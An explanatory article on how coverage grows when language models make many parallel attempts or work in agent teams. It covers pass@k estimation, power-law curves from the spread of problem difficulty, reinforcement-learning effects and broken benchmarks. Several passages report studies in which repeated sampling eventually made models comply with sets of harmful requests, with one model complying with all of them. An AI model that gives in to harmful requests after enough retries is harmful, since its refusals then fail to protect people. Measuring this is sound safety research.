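# Scaling the number of agents and parallel samples in language-model problem solving

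## What it means to run more attempts or more agents

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, in English. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it normally picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. Two runs on the same problem therefore tend to differ, and one may reach the right answer where the other doesn't, so it can help to run a model many times on one problem. Researchers call this parallel scaling. It is a form of test-time scaling, which means any method of getting better results from a trained model by using more computation each time someone uses it.

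Laboratories now run thousands of copies at once. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof from a group of roughly 10,000 working together. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a laboratory can have as many researchers as its chips will run, so anyone forecasting automated AI research has to guess how much the extra copies add. The forecasting model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes an exponent for diminishing returns to more labour. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, progress speeds up only if a parameter r exceeds 1, and r depends partly on how much researchers working in parallel reduce each other's productivity. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026)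 objects that in standard growth models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. He adds that the limits on parallel research have barely been studied.

### Picking, voting and dividing the work

An attempt, or sample, is one complete run on a problem, started from scratch. It may be a few lines of algebra, or the model may work as an agent and take many steps with tools such as a code runner or a search engine. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop, with the result of each action feeding into the next. The whole loop counts as one attempt, however many steps it takes. For example, when Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had a model fix reported faults in real software projects, they counted its entire exchange with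 its code-editing tools as a single attempt.

The simplest way to use multiple copies of a model is to run k separate attempts and keep the one that a verifier ranks highest. This is called best-of-k, or best-of-N in many papers. The verifier is whatever judges whether an attempt is correct. It can be a proof checker such as Lean for a formal proof, or a set of tests for a program. For a word problem in ordinary English, it may have to be a reward model (a model trained to score answers), another language model or a person. Best-of-k can return a right answer only if some attempt finds one and the verifier selects it.

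Majority voting needs no verifier, because the system simply returns the most common answer among the attempts. It suits problems whose answers can match exactly, such as a number or a choice from a list, and works poorly for programs, since two correct programs seldom match line for line. Voting also requires the correct answer to be the most common one, whereas best-of-k with a good verifier needs only one correct attempt. Suppose ten attempts at a sum produce the correct answer, 42, three times, 40 five times, and two other numbers once each. A reliable verifier would pick 42, but voting returns 40.

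Agents can also divide the work and communicate, which makes them a multi-agent system. Often one agent leads. In a test described in an Anthropic post, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, a lead agent had several subagents search for all the board members of a long list of technology companies. Other teams have no leader. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agents had no roles or assigned tasks. Each had its own workspace and could post and read notes on a shared forum. Communication lets one agent build on what another has found, but it also creates problems that separate attempts don't have. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of coding agents that edit the same files and produce conflicting changes.

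These arrangements can be nested, with a whole team counting as one attempt. Wang and colleagues, for example, run many small teams side by side and keep the best team's result.

An alternative to running more attempts or agents is to let one agent work longer. A long run can build on its own earlier findings, whereas each fresh attempt has to repeat the opening steps. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues for using more computing on each answer because, once parallel attempts have solved the easy problems, they often need exponentially more computing to solve each further one. But long runs can stall too. On a machine-learning task scored out of 100, Wang and colleagues found that an agent averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Using the same agent-hours for separate 6-hour attempts and keeping the best one worked better, and a team of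 two working for 6 hours did better still. They varied run length only on this task, so the result is weak evidence about long runs in general. An exponent λ can describe how parallel work compares with longer work, where N parallel workers achieve as much as one worker given N^λ times the effort. If λ = 1, parallel work is as effective as giving one worker the same total effort.

### Coverage and how to estimate it

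Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Papers on code call it pass@k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

The gain from running more attempts comes from problems that the model solves some of the time. Chen and colleagues give three examples for which Codex's single-attempt success rate, p, is 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaged over the three problems, this probability is 36% for one attempt, 63% for ten and 80% for a hundred. With a hundred attempts, Codex is almost certain to solve the two easier problems, but all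 hundred attempts at the hardest one still fail about 60% of the time.

Nobody knows p in advance, so coverage needs an estimate. One could run k attempts per problem and count the problems with a success, but a single round of this swings a good deal with luck. Chen and colleagues ran more attempts than they needed, n = 200 per problem for values of k up to 100, and counted the c correct ones. They then worked out what share of all possible groups of k attempts, taken from the n, would include at least one correct attempt:

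pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator counts all groups of k attempts, and the numerator counts the groups in which every attempt failed. The figure for a test set is the average of this quantity over its problems.

Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k is 5. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five, C(8, 5) = 56 contain only failures. The estimated chance that at least one of five attempts is correct is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

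Chen and colleagues warn that using the observed success rate as p gives a biased estimate, and the bias is downward. With the observed rate of 2 in 10, this method gives 1 − 0.8^5, or about 0.67. When p = 0.5 and n = k = 2, for example, the true pass@2 is 0.75. Two attempts produce no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. Using the observed rate gives estimates of 0, 0.75 and 1 for these outcomes, with a weighted average of 0.625. The formula gives 0, 1 and 1, with a weighted average of 0.75, which is the true value.

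Coverage is also the score that best-of-k would get with a perfect verifier, so it is an upper bound on the score with any real verifier.

### Four meanings of "more agents help"

Saying that more agents help may mean that they solve more problems. This is a claim about coverage, which rose from 28.8% to 70.2% for Codex. Coverage can rise even if nobody can tell which attempt is correct.

Many tasks, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip, have no right answer, only better and worse ones. Running more agents on such a task improves the expected best result because there are more runs to choose from, although the typical run is no better. Wang and colleagues measure the expected best in much the same way that Chen and colleagues measure coverage, by taking every possible group of N runs from a larger pool and averaging the groups' best scores. In their worked example, five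 runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, so the expected best is 5.4 for one run, 7.1 for two and 9 for all five.

A user who wants one answer cares about accuracy, meaning how often that answer is right, and accuracy can be far lower than coverage. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and at least one of a hundred attempts was correct on 77.5%. To simulate having no tests for choosing among the hundred, Chen and colleagues returned the attempt to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, which was correct on 44.5% of the problems. The hundred attempts therefore raised coverage by about 40 percentage points but accuracy by only about 7. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap for newer agents, which had to choose one result by judging their own runs individually, comparing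 them in pairs or taking a majority vote.

The remaining meaning is speed. Ten agents that each read a tenth of a set of documents may find only what one agent would have found, but they finish sooner. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's figure that using tools in parallel in its Claude Research product cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. Greater speed does not imply greater accuracy, and a hundred separate attempts at one problem can raise coverage without finishing sooner than a single attempt.

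### What the horizontal axis counts

A curve of any of these gains also depends on whether it is plotted against elapsed time or tokens. Attempts that run in parallel take about as long as the slowest of them, so with enough hardware, a hundred attempts take little longer than one but use about a hundred times as many tokens.

Systems with different numbers of agents can also differ in how many tokens they use. Claude Research, a multi-agent system, beat a single agent running Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test of research questions, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI attributes many of the improvements from such systems to the extra tokens. A fair test of teamwork would give the single agent the same number of tokens, though Epoch AI doubts that models of the time could have used that many well in one continuous run.

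Money can reverse a ranking. Brown and colleagues compared three models of 2024 on software faults, at the prices of that year and with the same tools:

| Model | Attempts per fault | Faults fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

DeepSeek's model was the weakest of the three on a single attempt, but it was the best choice for a buyer with a fixed budget, as long as the project's tests could pick out the successful attempt. Wang and colleagues reported a similar case in their 2026 experiments. In translating mathematics into machine-checkable form, eight teams of ten agents running a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 52.0 points, while five agents running OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6-sol scored 47.9 for the same money. The small model looks wasteful if you count agents,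 since it used 80 rather than 5. At equal cost, the small model's teams won on only four of the eight tasks compared.

The scale of the axis also changes the shape of the curve. Brown and colleagues found that coverage often rises almost in a straight line when each step along the axis multiplies the number of attempts by ten. On an ordinary axis, the same curve flattens early, because going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 adds only about as much coverage as going from 10 to 100 but takes a hundred times as many additional attempts.

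OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run can be placed on all four axes. It involved about 10,000 agents, reached the proof in about 88 hours and used approximately 130 billion output tokens. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) gives the cost as "millions of dollars". But a single run provides only one point on each axis, and measuring how results change with scale requires running the same problems at many different sizes.

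## How many problems get solved as independent attempts multiply

DeepMind measured a curve of this kind with AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. Each contest problem has a description in English and a few example inputs and outputs, and a program counts as correct if it passes a hidden set of tests. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) had their models write up to a million programs per problem but submitted at most ten. They first ran every program on the example tests, which eliminated about 99% of them. For many problems that still left thousands of candidates, so they ran the remaining programs on additional inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and submitted one program from each of the largest groups.

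On a validation set, AlphaCode solved 21.0% of problems with 1,000 programs each, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. Li and colleagues describe the gain as roughly constant for each tenfold increase, tapering slightly at the largest numbers. The gain depended on how they chose which ten programs to submit. When they chose at random, writing more programs made no difference. Submitting every program scored well above any selection of ten. In simulations of ten recent contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% of participants with ten submissions per problem, and in the top 48.8% without that limit.

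### Ten thousand attempts on five benchmarks

Brown and colleagues tested whether the pattern seen with AlphaCode held for other models and more kinds of task. They used school word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH), 130 problems for the proof checker Lean (MiniF2F-MATH), the contest problems DeepMind had collected for AlphaCode (CodeContests) and faults in real software projects (SWE-bench Lite). On the first four, they ran 10,000 attempts per problem with the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. On SWE-bench Lite, where attempts cost more, they ran 250 per fault with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

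Coverage rose on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. Some of the steepest gains came from very weak models. Pythia-160M, with only 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. But no model in the Pythia family solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they were trained on too little code.

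Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula describes most of their curves:

log(c) ≈ a·k^b

Here c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are negative constants fitted separately to each model and task. With one attempt, k^b is 1, so a is the logarithm of the single-attempt success rate. As k grows, k^b approaches 0 and coverage approaches 100%. For example, a curve through the two SWE-bench Lite figures has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. At five attempts it gives 27%, a little under the 29.62% that Brown and colleagues measured. At 2,500 attempts it gives 70%, but this estimate is much less reliable because the formula approaches 100% even if some of the problems are impossible.

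The formula fits worst on MiniF2F-MATH, where the curve for the smaller Llama model clearly departs from it. Brown and colleagues consider the formula less exact than the laws relating a model's performance to training compute. Coverage follows such a formula only for some distributions of problem difficulty.

They also found that, within a model family, coverage curves are S-shaped when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and that sliding the curves sideways makes them nearly coincide. Going from 20% to 40% coverage, for example, therefore takes about the same multiple of attempts for a weak model as for a strong one, although the weak model needs more attempts to reach 20%. Li and colleagues had found that larger models gained more from each tenfold increase in attempts. The two findings may still be compatible, since an S-curve is shallow at the bottom and AlphaCode's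 smaller models could have been lower on it.

### Coverage that selection could not use

GSM8K and MATH have no automatic checker, so Brown and colleagues tried three substitutes: a majority vote, the answer a reward model scored highest, and a vote weighted by those scores. All three stopped improving at around 100 attempts (several hundred, according to the paper's abstract). With the smaller Llama model on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the best result from any selection method rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

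The extra coverage came from problems that the model solves perhaps once in a hundred attempts. A correct answer that rare seldom wins a vote, and the reward model was not good enough to identify it. Brown and colleagues checked whether the rare correct answers were flukes by reading the reasoning behind 105 correct GSM8K answers. The reasoning was sound in 96 of them, so a better verifier could have used it to identify correct answers.

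*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* used GPT-5 as a stronger judge to choose among other models' agent runs, but the results still lagged behind coverage. GPT-5 sometimes rejected a correct run even when it was the only one to assess.

### What reinforcement learning does to the curve

Since late 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to improve reasoning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the coverage of models before this training, called base models, with their coverage after it. The trained models did much better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually passed them between tens and hundreds of attempts. On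 the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, success at a single attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage at 256 attempts fell.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but leaves it unable to solve some others that it could solve before. On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model did. If they are right, the model that does best with a single attempt may not do best with a thousand. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, instead raised coverage at every number of attempts.

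One objection is that base models guess. Many mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, and a model that makes enough different guesses will sometimes get it right. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by another language model. On this measure, the trained model outperformed the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

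Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning on the hardest problems. Of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in under 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one attempt with sound reasoning. On AIME 2024 the count was 5 out of 6, which is too few problems to settle much. They found the same crossing on programming problems, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Wen and colleagues' measure doesn't explain the programming result. It also depends on a judge that can make mistakes, although Wen and colleagues checked its reliability by hand.

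Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the crossings were real. Coverage estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts, so two curves can easily cross by chance. Yang required statistical evidence of both an early lead and a later deficit on the same problems. Of nine publicly available trained models, four of them from Yue and colleagues' study, only one met this standard, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of tests. This is weak evidence that the curves don't cross, because Yang calculates that, for one of the models, the test would detect a real deficit only about a fifth of the time.

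Limits on response length also distorted the comparison. Base models tend to write longer answers and run out of tokens before finishing, and unfinished answers count as wrong. DeepScaleR, a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, never fell behind its base model under a limit of 8,000 tokens but did under a limit of 32,000.

Yang then ran a cleaner comparison, using the 32,000-token limit and 1,060 problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data. DeepScaleR led its base model by 7.6 points at one attempt and trailed it by 2.0 points at 128. A second model of the same size showed a similar pattern, while two models with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable deficit. Four models that Yang trained by reinforcement learning fell behind their base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. So the effect is real for some models, but in the public models where Yang could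 confirm it, the deficit was much smaller than the 9 points on Minerva.

The loss came from the 2–3% of problems that the base model could solve and the trained model could not, because it kept giving the same wrong answer. Training had uneven effects even on two AIME 2024 problems that the base model had each solved 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, the second 1.5-billion-parameter model, ProRL, solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. A possible explanation, from *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), is that training uses only a limited number of attempts at each problem and can settle on the wrong kind of solution.

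Reinforcement learning can also make new problems solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed 256 times out of 256 and found that some became solvable during training, though losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. Part of the gain is luck. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 500 goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so a second batch from the unchanged base model would solve a few as well. Stronger evidence comes from a further experiment that trained only on problems where all eight practice attempts had failed. Coverage at 256 attempts then rose above the base model's on both benchmarks tested.

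The choice of training problems and rewards also affects how many problems a model solves over many attempts. In *Beyond Pass@1* (2025), a model given standard training stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts on AIME problems, but not on MATH-500, an easier set. Training on varied versions of the problems kept the model ahead on both. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) changes the reward so that training aims to improve the best attempt in a group rather than the average one. This keeps the attempts more varied, and the model solves more problems.

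The results so far concern models that write one answer and stop. For agents that act over many turns, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that trained agents stayed ahead of the base model as the number of attempts grew on four tasks, including programming and database queries. The advantage shrank when the agents had few turns, and on some tasks it reversed. Much of the advantage seems to come from recovering after errors. Starting from the same mistake in a programming task, a trained agent went on to succeed 38.5% of the time and the base model 22.9%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that each step of a successful run is plausible under the base model but that the model hardly ever produces the whole sequence, in which case even many attempts won't produce it.

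Yue and colleagues' result therefore holds more narrowly than they first stated. Some small models lose a little coverage at large numbers of attempts, but there is no evidence yet that agents with enough turns do.

### Curves for models of 2025 and 2026

Recent models are expensive to run, so their curves usually cover few attempts. One of the longer curves comes from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems written by experts, and the curve covers its private problems in the three easier tiers.

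| Attempts per problem | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

Each doubling added less than the one before. GPT-5 gained 5.4 points when attempts went from one to two but only 1.5 when they went from 16 to 32, so its curve bends more than the nearly straight ones that Brown and colleagues often saw. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. To check, it ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them. But even 132 failures on a problem don't prove that the model can't solve it. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem.

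Together, all the runs of every model that Epoch AI had on file solved 57% of the problems. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other model had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the pool that could search the web, solved 14 such problems. At this point, adding a new tool seems to have helped more than making further attempts.

On the much harder fourth tier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs. The two sets only partly overlapped, so the runs together solved eight problems (17%).

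Coding and security agents from 2026 show sizeable gains from the first few attempts:

- On *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 67.1% with one attempt and 79.2% with four. If every task had been equally hard, four attempts would have solved about 99%.
- On the games category of *CUA-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 tasks at the first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three. With so few tasks and a single sequence of attempts, the jump from 11 to 17 could owe a good deal to luck. Ten of the 18 succeeded every time.
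- In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents on work other than fixing reported faults, scores were two to three times lower when a task counted only if all three attempts succeeded than when one success was enough. Many tasks are therefore ones that an agent solves only some of the time.

These numbers are hard to compare with each other or with older ones. Rute (2026) points out on the Lean community's forum that one "attempt" may now be an agent that makes thousands of calls to language models. Some developers multiply all the nested calls when they report pass@n, while others count only the outermost runs. As a result, Hilbert and AlephProver, two theorem-proving systems with similar designs and similarly large budgets, appear on the same leaderboard with very different values of n.

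### Solved benchmarks and broken ones

On some benchmarks, more attempts can now add little. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B each solve more than 92% of SWE-bench Pro v2 in one attempt, excluding a subset of hard tasks. Further attempts could raise that by 8 points at most. Even on the hard subset, GPT-5.6-Luna solves about 78%. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, an earlier benchmark in the same family. Its February 2026 notice, cited in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), said the benchmark "no longer measures frontier coding capabilities".

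A curve can also flatten below 100% because the remaining tasks are broken. Brown and colleagues found a clear case in GSM8K, where the larger Llama model solved all but one of their 128 problems and failed that one in all 10,000 attempts. The official answer gave a gambler's average loss as $3 per race, but the correct figure was $3.50. The smaller Llama model sometimes answered $3 and was marked correct, so its coverage on this problem was higher only because of the benchmark's error.

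Faulty tests have the same effect in coding benchmarks. Of the 122 CodeContests problems that came with Python solutions listed as correct, 35 had at least one that failed the tests. On SWE-bench Lite, 34 problems (11.3%) had tests that could give different verdicts on the same program. Brown and colleagues ran those tests 11 times and took the majority verdict. The curve looked similar when they left the 34 problems out.

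Weak tests inflate measured coverage, since every additional attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass. Li and colleagues estimated that in earlier collections of programming problems, 30–60% of the programs that passed all the tests were wrong. They wrote extra tests for CodeContests, which reduced the figure to 4%. FrontierMath problems are designed to have answers that are hard to guess, such as very large integers.

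When Epoch AI estimated the FrontierMath ceilings in 2025, it assumed that at most 10% of the problems contained errors. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of them. That share is close to the 43% that no model had solved in 2025, but the two groups may differ, because a problem with an error may still be solvable. Errors probably lowered the 2025 ceiling, but the old curves can't show by how much.

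A formal proof can be checked without an answer key. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom assembled 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and an AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them on a budget of $300 per problem. By late October, according to Epoch AI (2026), mathematicians, AI systems or both had solved 17 of the 68. The official runs give each model only one attempt per problem, so they supply only the first point of a coverage curve.

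## Why the curves flatten: the spread of problem difficulty

If a model's attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. With p = 0.2, it is 11% after ten attempts and 1% after twenty. A model would solve about 99% of a benchmark of such problems with twenty attempts at each, but many of the curves that Brown and colleagues measured were still rising after thousands.

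Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analyzed the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems and repeated attempts to get other models to comply with 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. It fell slowly only when they averaged it over the whole set, so the flattening had to come from differences between the problems.

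### How averaging slows the curve

A model solves most of the easy problems in its first few attempts. The remaining problems are harder on average, so the next attempt solves a smaller share of them.

A worked example needs a distribution of p across problems. A common choice is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β and a mean of α/(α + β). A small α puts many problems close to p = 0. For example, Beta(0.2, 0.8) has a mean of 0.2, but p is below 1% for 37% of the problems and below 0.01% for 15% of them.

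With this distribution, the problems still unsolved before attempt number j have an average success rate of exactly 0.2/j. The first attempt therefore solves 20% of the problems, the second solves 10% of the rest, the third 6.7% of what remains, and so on. The share still unsolved after k attempts is

(1 − 0.2/1) × (1 − 0.2/2) × … × (1 − 0.2/k)

For small x, 1 − x is close to e^(−x), so the product is roughly proportional to e raised to the power −0.2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k). The sum in brackets grows like the natural logarithm of k, so the product is roughly proportional to k^(−0.2). With the constant included, failure is about 0.86 × k^(−0.2).

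| Attempts | Coverage if every p = 0.2 | Coverage if p follows Beta(0.2, 0.8) | Average p of the problems still unsolved (Beta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 66% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 78% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 86% | 0.002% |

This relation is a power law, meaning that one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−0.2), or 0.63. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is 32 times as many for α = 0.2. If every problem had p = 0.2, about three more attempts would halve the failure rate.

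Using the average p for every problem therefore makes repeated attempts look better than they are, as *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns. *Bank-World* (2026), which tested agents eight times on each of 25 banking tasks, shows how large the spread can be. In one setting, an agent running Opus failed 8 tasks every time, passed 6 every time and passed the other 11 sometimes. Two attempts at the same task both succeeded 33% of the time. If all the tasks had been equally hard, this rate would imply p = 0.57, and the agent would fail all eight attempts on only about one task in 900.

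### Why a power law needs many nearly impossible problems

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the Beta distribution is only one case of a general rule. After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved any problem with p far above 1/k and almost certainly failed any with p far below it. The failure rate is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. It falls as k^(−b) only if the share of problems with p below x shrinks as x^b for small x.

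To make this exact, suppose the density of problems near zero is C·p^(b−1), where C is a constant. The average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)^k over this density. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk). Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, then substitute z = pk, which gives

failure ≈ C·k^(−b) × ∫ z^(b−1) e^(−z) dz = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

The integral from zero to infinity equals Γ(b), which is fixed for any given b, so only k^(−b) changes with the number of attempts.

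Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, a coverage curve that follows a power law at large k implies a density of this form near zero. Their proofs concern −log(coverage), the quantity in Brown and colleagues' formula. This quantity nearly equals the failure rate once coverage is high.

Without the nearly impossible problems, there would be no power law. If p ranged evenly from 0.1 to 0.5, for example, the failure rate would fall exponentially. Similarly, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 eventually complied with all of the harmful requests, and its failure rate fell faster than any power law.

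Schaeffer and colleagues can only guess why so many benchmarks have this distribution. They suggest that benchmark designers try to include a range of difficulties, and that researchers may be more interested in publishing curves that follow a neat law. If they are right, the exponent partly reflects how people chose the problems, and a new benchmark could give a different exponent.

### Levi's model and a rival explanation

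Levi (2024) had derived the same kind of curve a few months earlier in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*. In this model, a system has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it, and the probability of failure varies between answers according to a Beta distribution. Because this distribution describes failure instead of success, its β corresponds to b above. Fits to Brown and colleagues' curves gave a β of about 0.35, which means that most problems were hard for the models. Levi also multiplied coverage by a factor A, the highest coverage that any number of attempts could reach.

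Levi then showed that a very different assumption fits the curves about as well. Under this assumption, every problem is equally hard, but the attempts resemble one another, so k attempts are equivalent to only 1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ) independent ones. A larger κ means more resemblance. The average curve alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Other evidence also favours the spread of difficulty as the explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues' curves for single problems fell exponentially, which they would not do if later attempts were less likely to succeed. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions in which a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. Each problem's success rate varied between sessions barely more than chance would produce. Levi found correlated errors in a small image model that tried repeatedly to reproduce 400 pictures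 of clothing, but the measure of correlation was averaged over pictures and would have been high simply because some pictures were harder than others.

### Tiny or zero

Modeling p with a Beta distribution assumes that every problem is solvable, which implies that coverage eventually approaches 100%. If p is exactly zero for some problems, coverage levels off at the fraction of problems with positive p. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* distinguishes this strict ceiling from a practical one, where p is positive but so small that the budget runs out before any sample succeeds.

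Coverage can level off in almost the same way whether the remaining problems are very hard or impossible. Suppose an attempt has a 20% chance of success on each of 80% of the problems, and a 1 in 10,000 chance on each of the rest. Coverage is 80% after 30 attempts and 81% after 300, but it would reach 93% after 10,000. If the hard problems were impossible, the curve would look almost the same up to 300 attempts but would never rise above 80%.

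No number of failures can prove that p, a model's chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, is zero. After n failures in a row, one can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failures. GPT-5's 132 failures on a FrontierMath problem show only that its p was probably below about 2%.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, examine Brown and colleagues' data, in which the larger Llama model failed 87 of 140 CodeContests problems in all 10,000 attempts. If the model has no chance of solving any of those 87, coverage can never exceed 38%. Singh and Singh also tried a standard statistical adjustment that treats each of these problems as having half a success in about 10,000 attempts. This raises coverage at 1,000 attempts only from 29% to 32%, but it would put coverage at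 100,000 attempts above 99%. The true figure at 100,000 attempts is probably between 38% and 99%, since faulty tests make some CodeContests problems impossible for any model.

### Predicting coverage from few attempts

Running 10,000 attempts per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict coverage at large k from a few dozen attempts. A common method is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of coverage against the logarithm of k, then extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the extended line often predicts coverage above 100%.

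A line fitted to the first few dozen attempts can mispredict the failure rate after thousands, partly because power laws usually hold only for large k. The failure rate may be the sum of a large part that shrinks quickly and a small part that shrinks slowly. The large part dominates the early attempts, so the line follows it, but the small part determines the failure rate after thousands. Fitting a line also treats the estimates at different values of k as independent, even though they come from the same attempts.

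A better approach is to estimate the distribution of p and then calculate coverage from it. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted problems into bins by measured success rate, with those that had no successes in the lowest bin, and fitted a distribution to the bin counts. On simulated data with a known exponent, this method's error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line. But Kazdan and colleagues found that it consistently underestimated coverage at large k.

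They instead fitted a Beta distribution directly to each problem's counts of successes and attempts, so that no successes in 2,000 attempts counts as stronger evidence of difficulty than none in 20. They also gave each new attempt to a problem with the fewest successes so far, choosing the least-tried one in a tie. Easy problems matter little here, because a model will solve a problem within a thousand attempts whether p is 0.25 or 0.75. On MATH, CodeContests and a set of harmful requests, this method came closest to the coverage measured from 10,000 attempts per problem.

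Even so, the prediction rests on the assumption that p follows a Beta distribution. Singh and Singh proved that some such assumption is generally unavoidable. With one attempt per problem, for example, a benchmark where every p is 0.5 gives the same results as one where half the problems are certain successes and half are impossible. A second attempt per problem would distinguish them, because coverage would rise to 75% on the first benchmark and stay at 50% on the second. With n attempts per problem, we can estimate the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, but coverage at k attempts depends on the averages of powers up to p^k. Adding problems makes the estimates more precise but doesn't provide the higher averages needed when k is greater than n.

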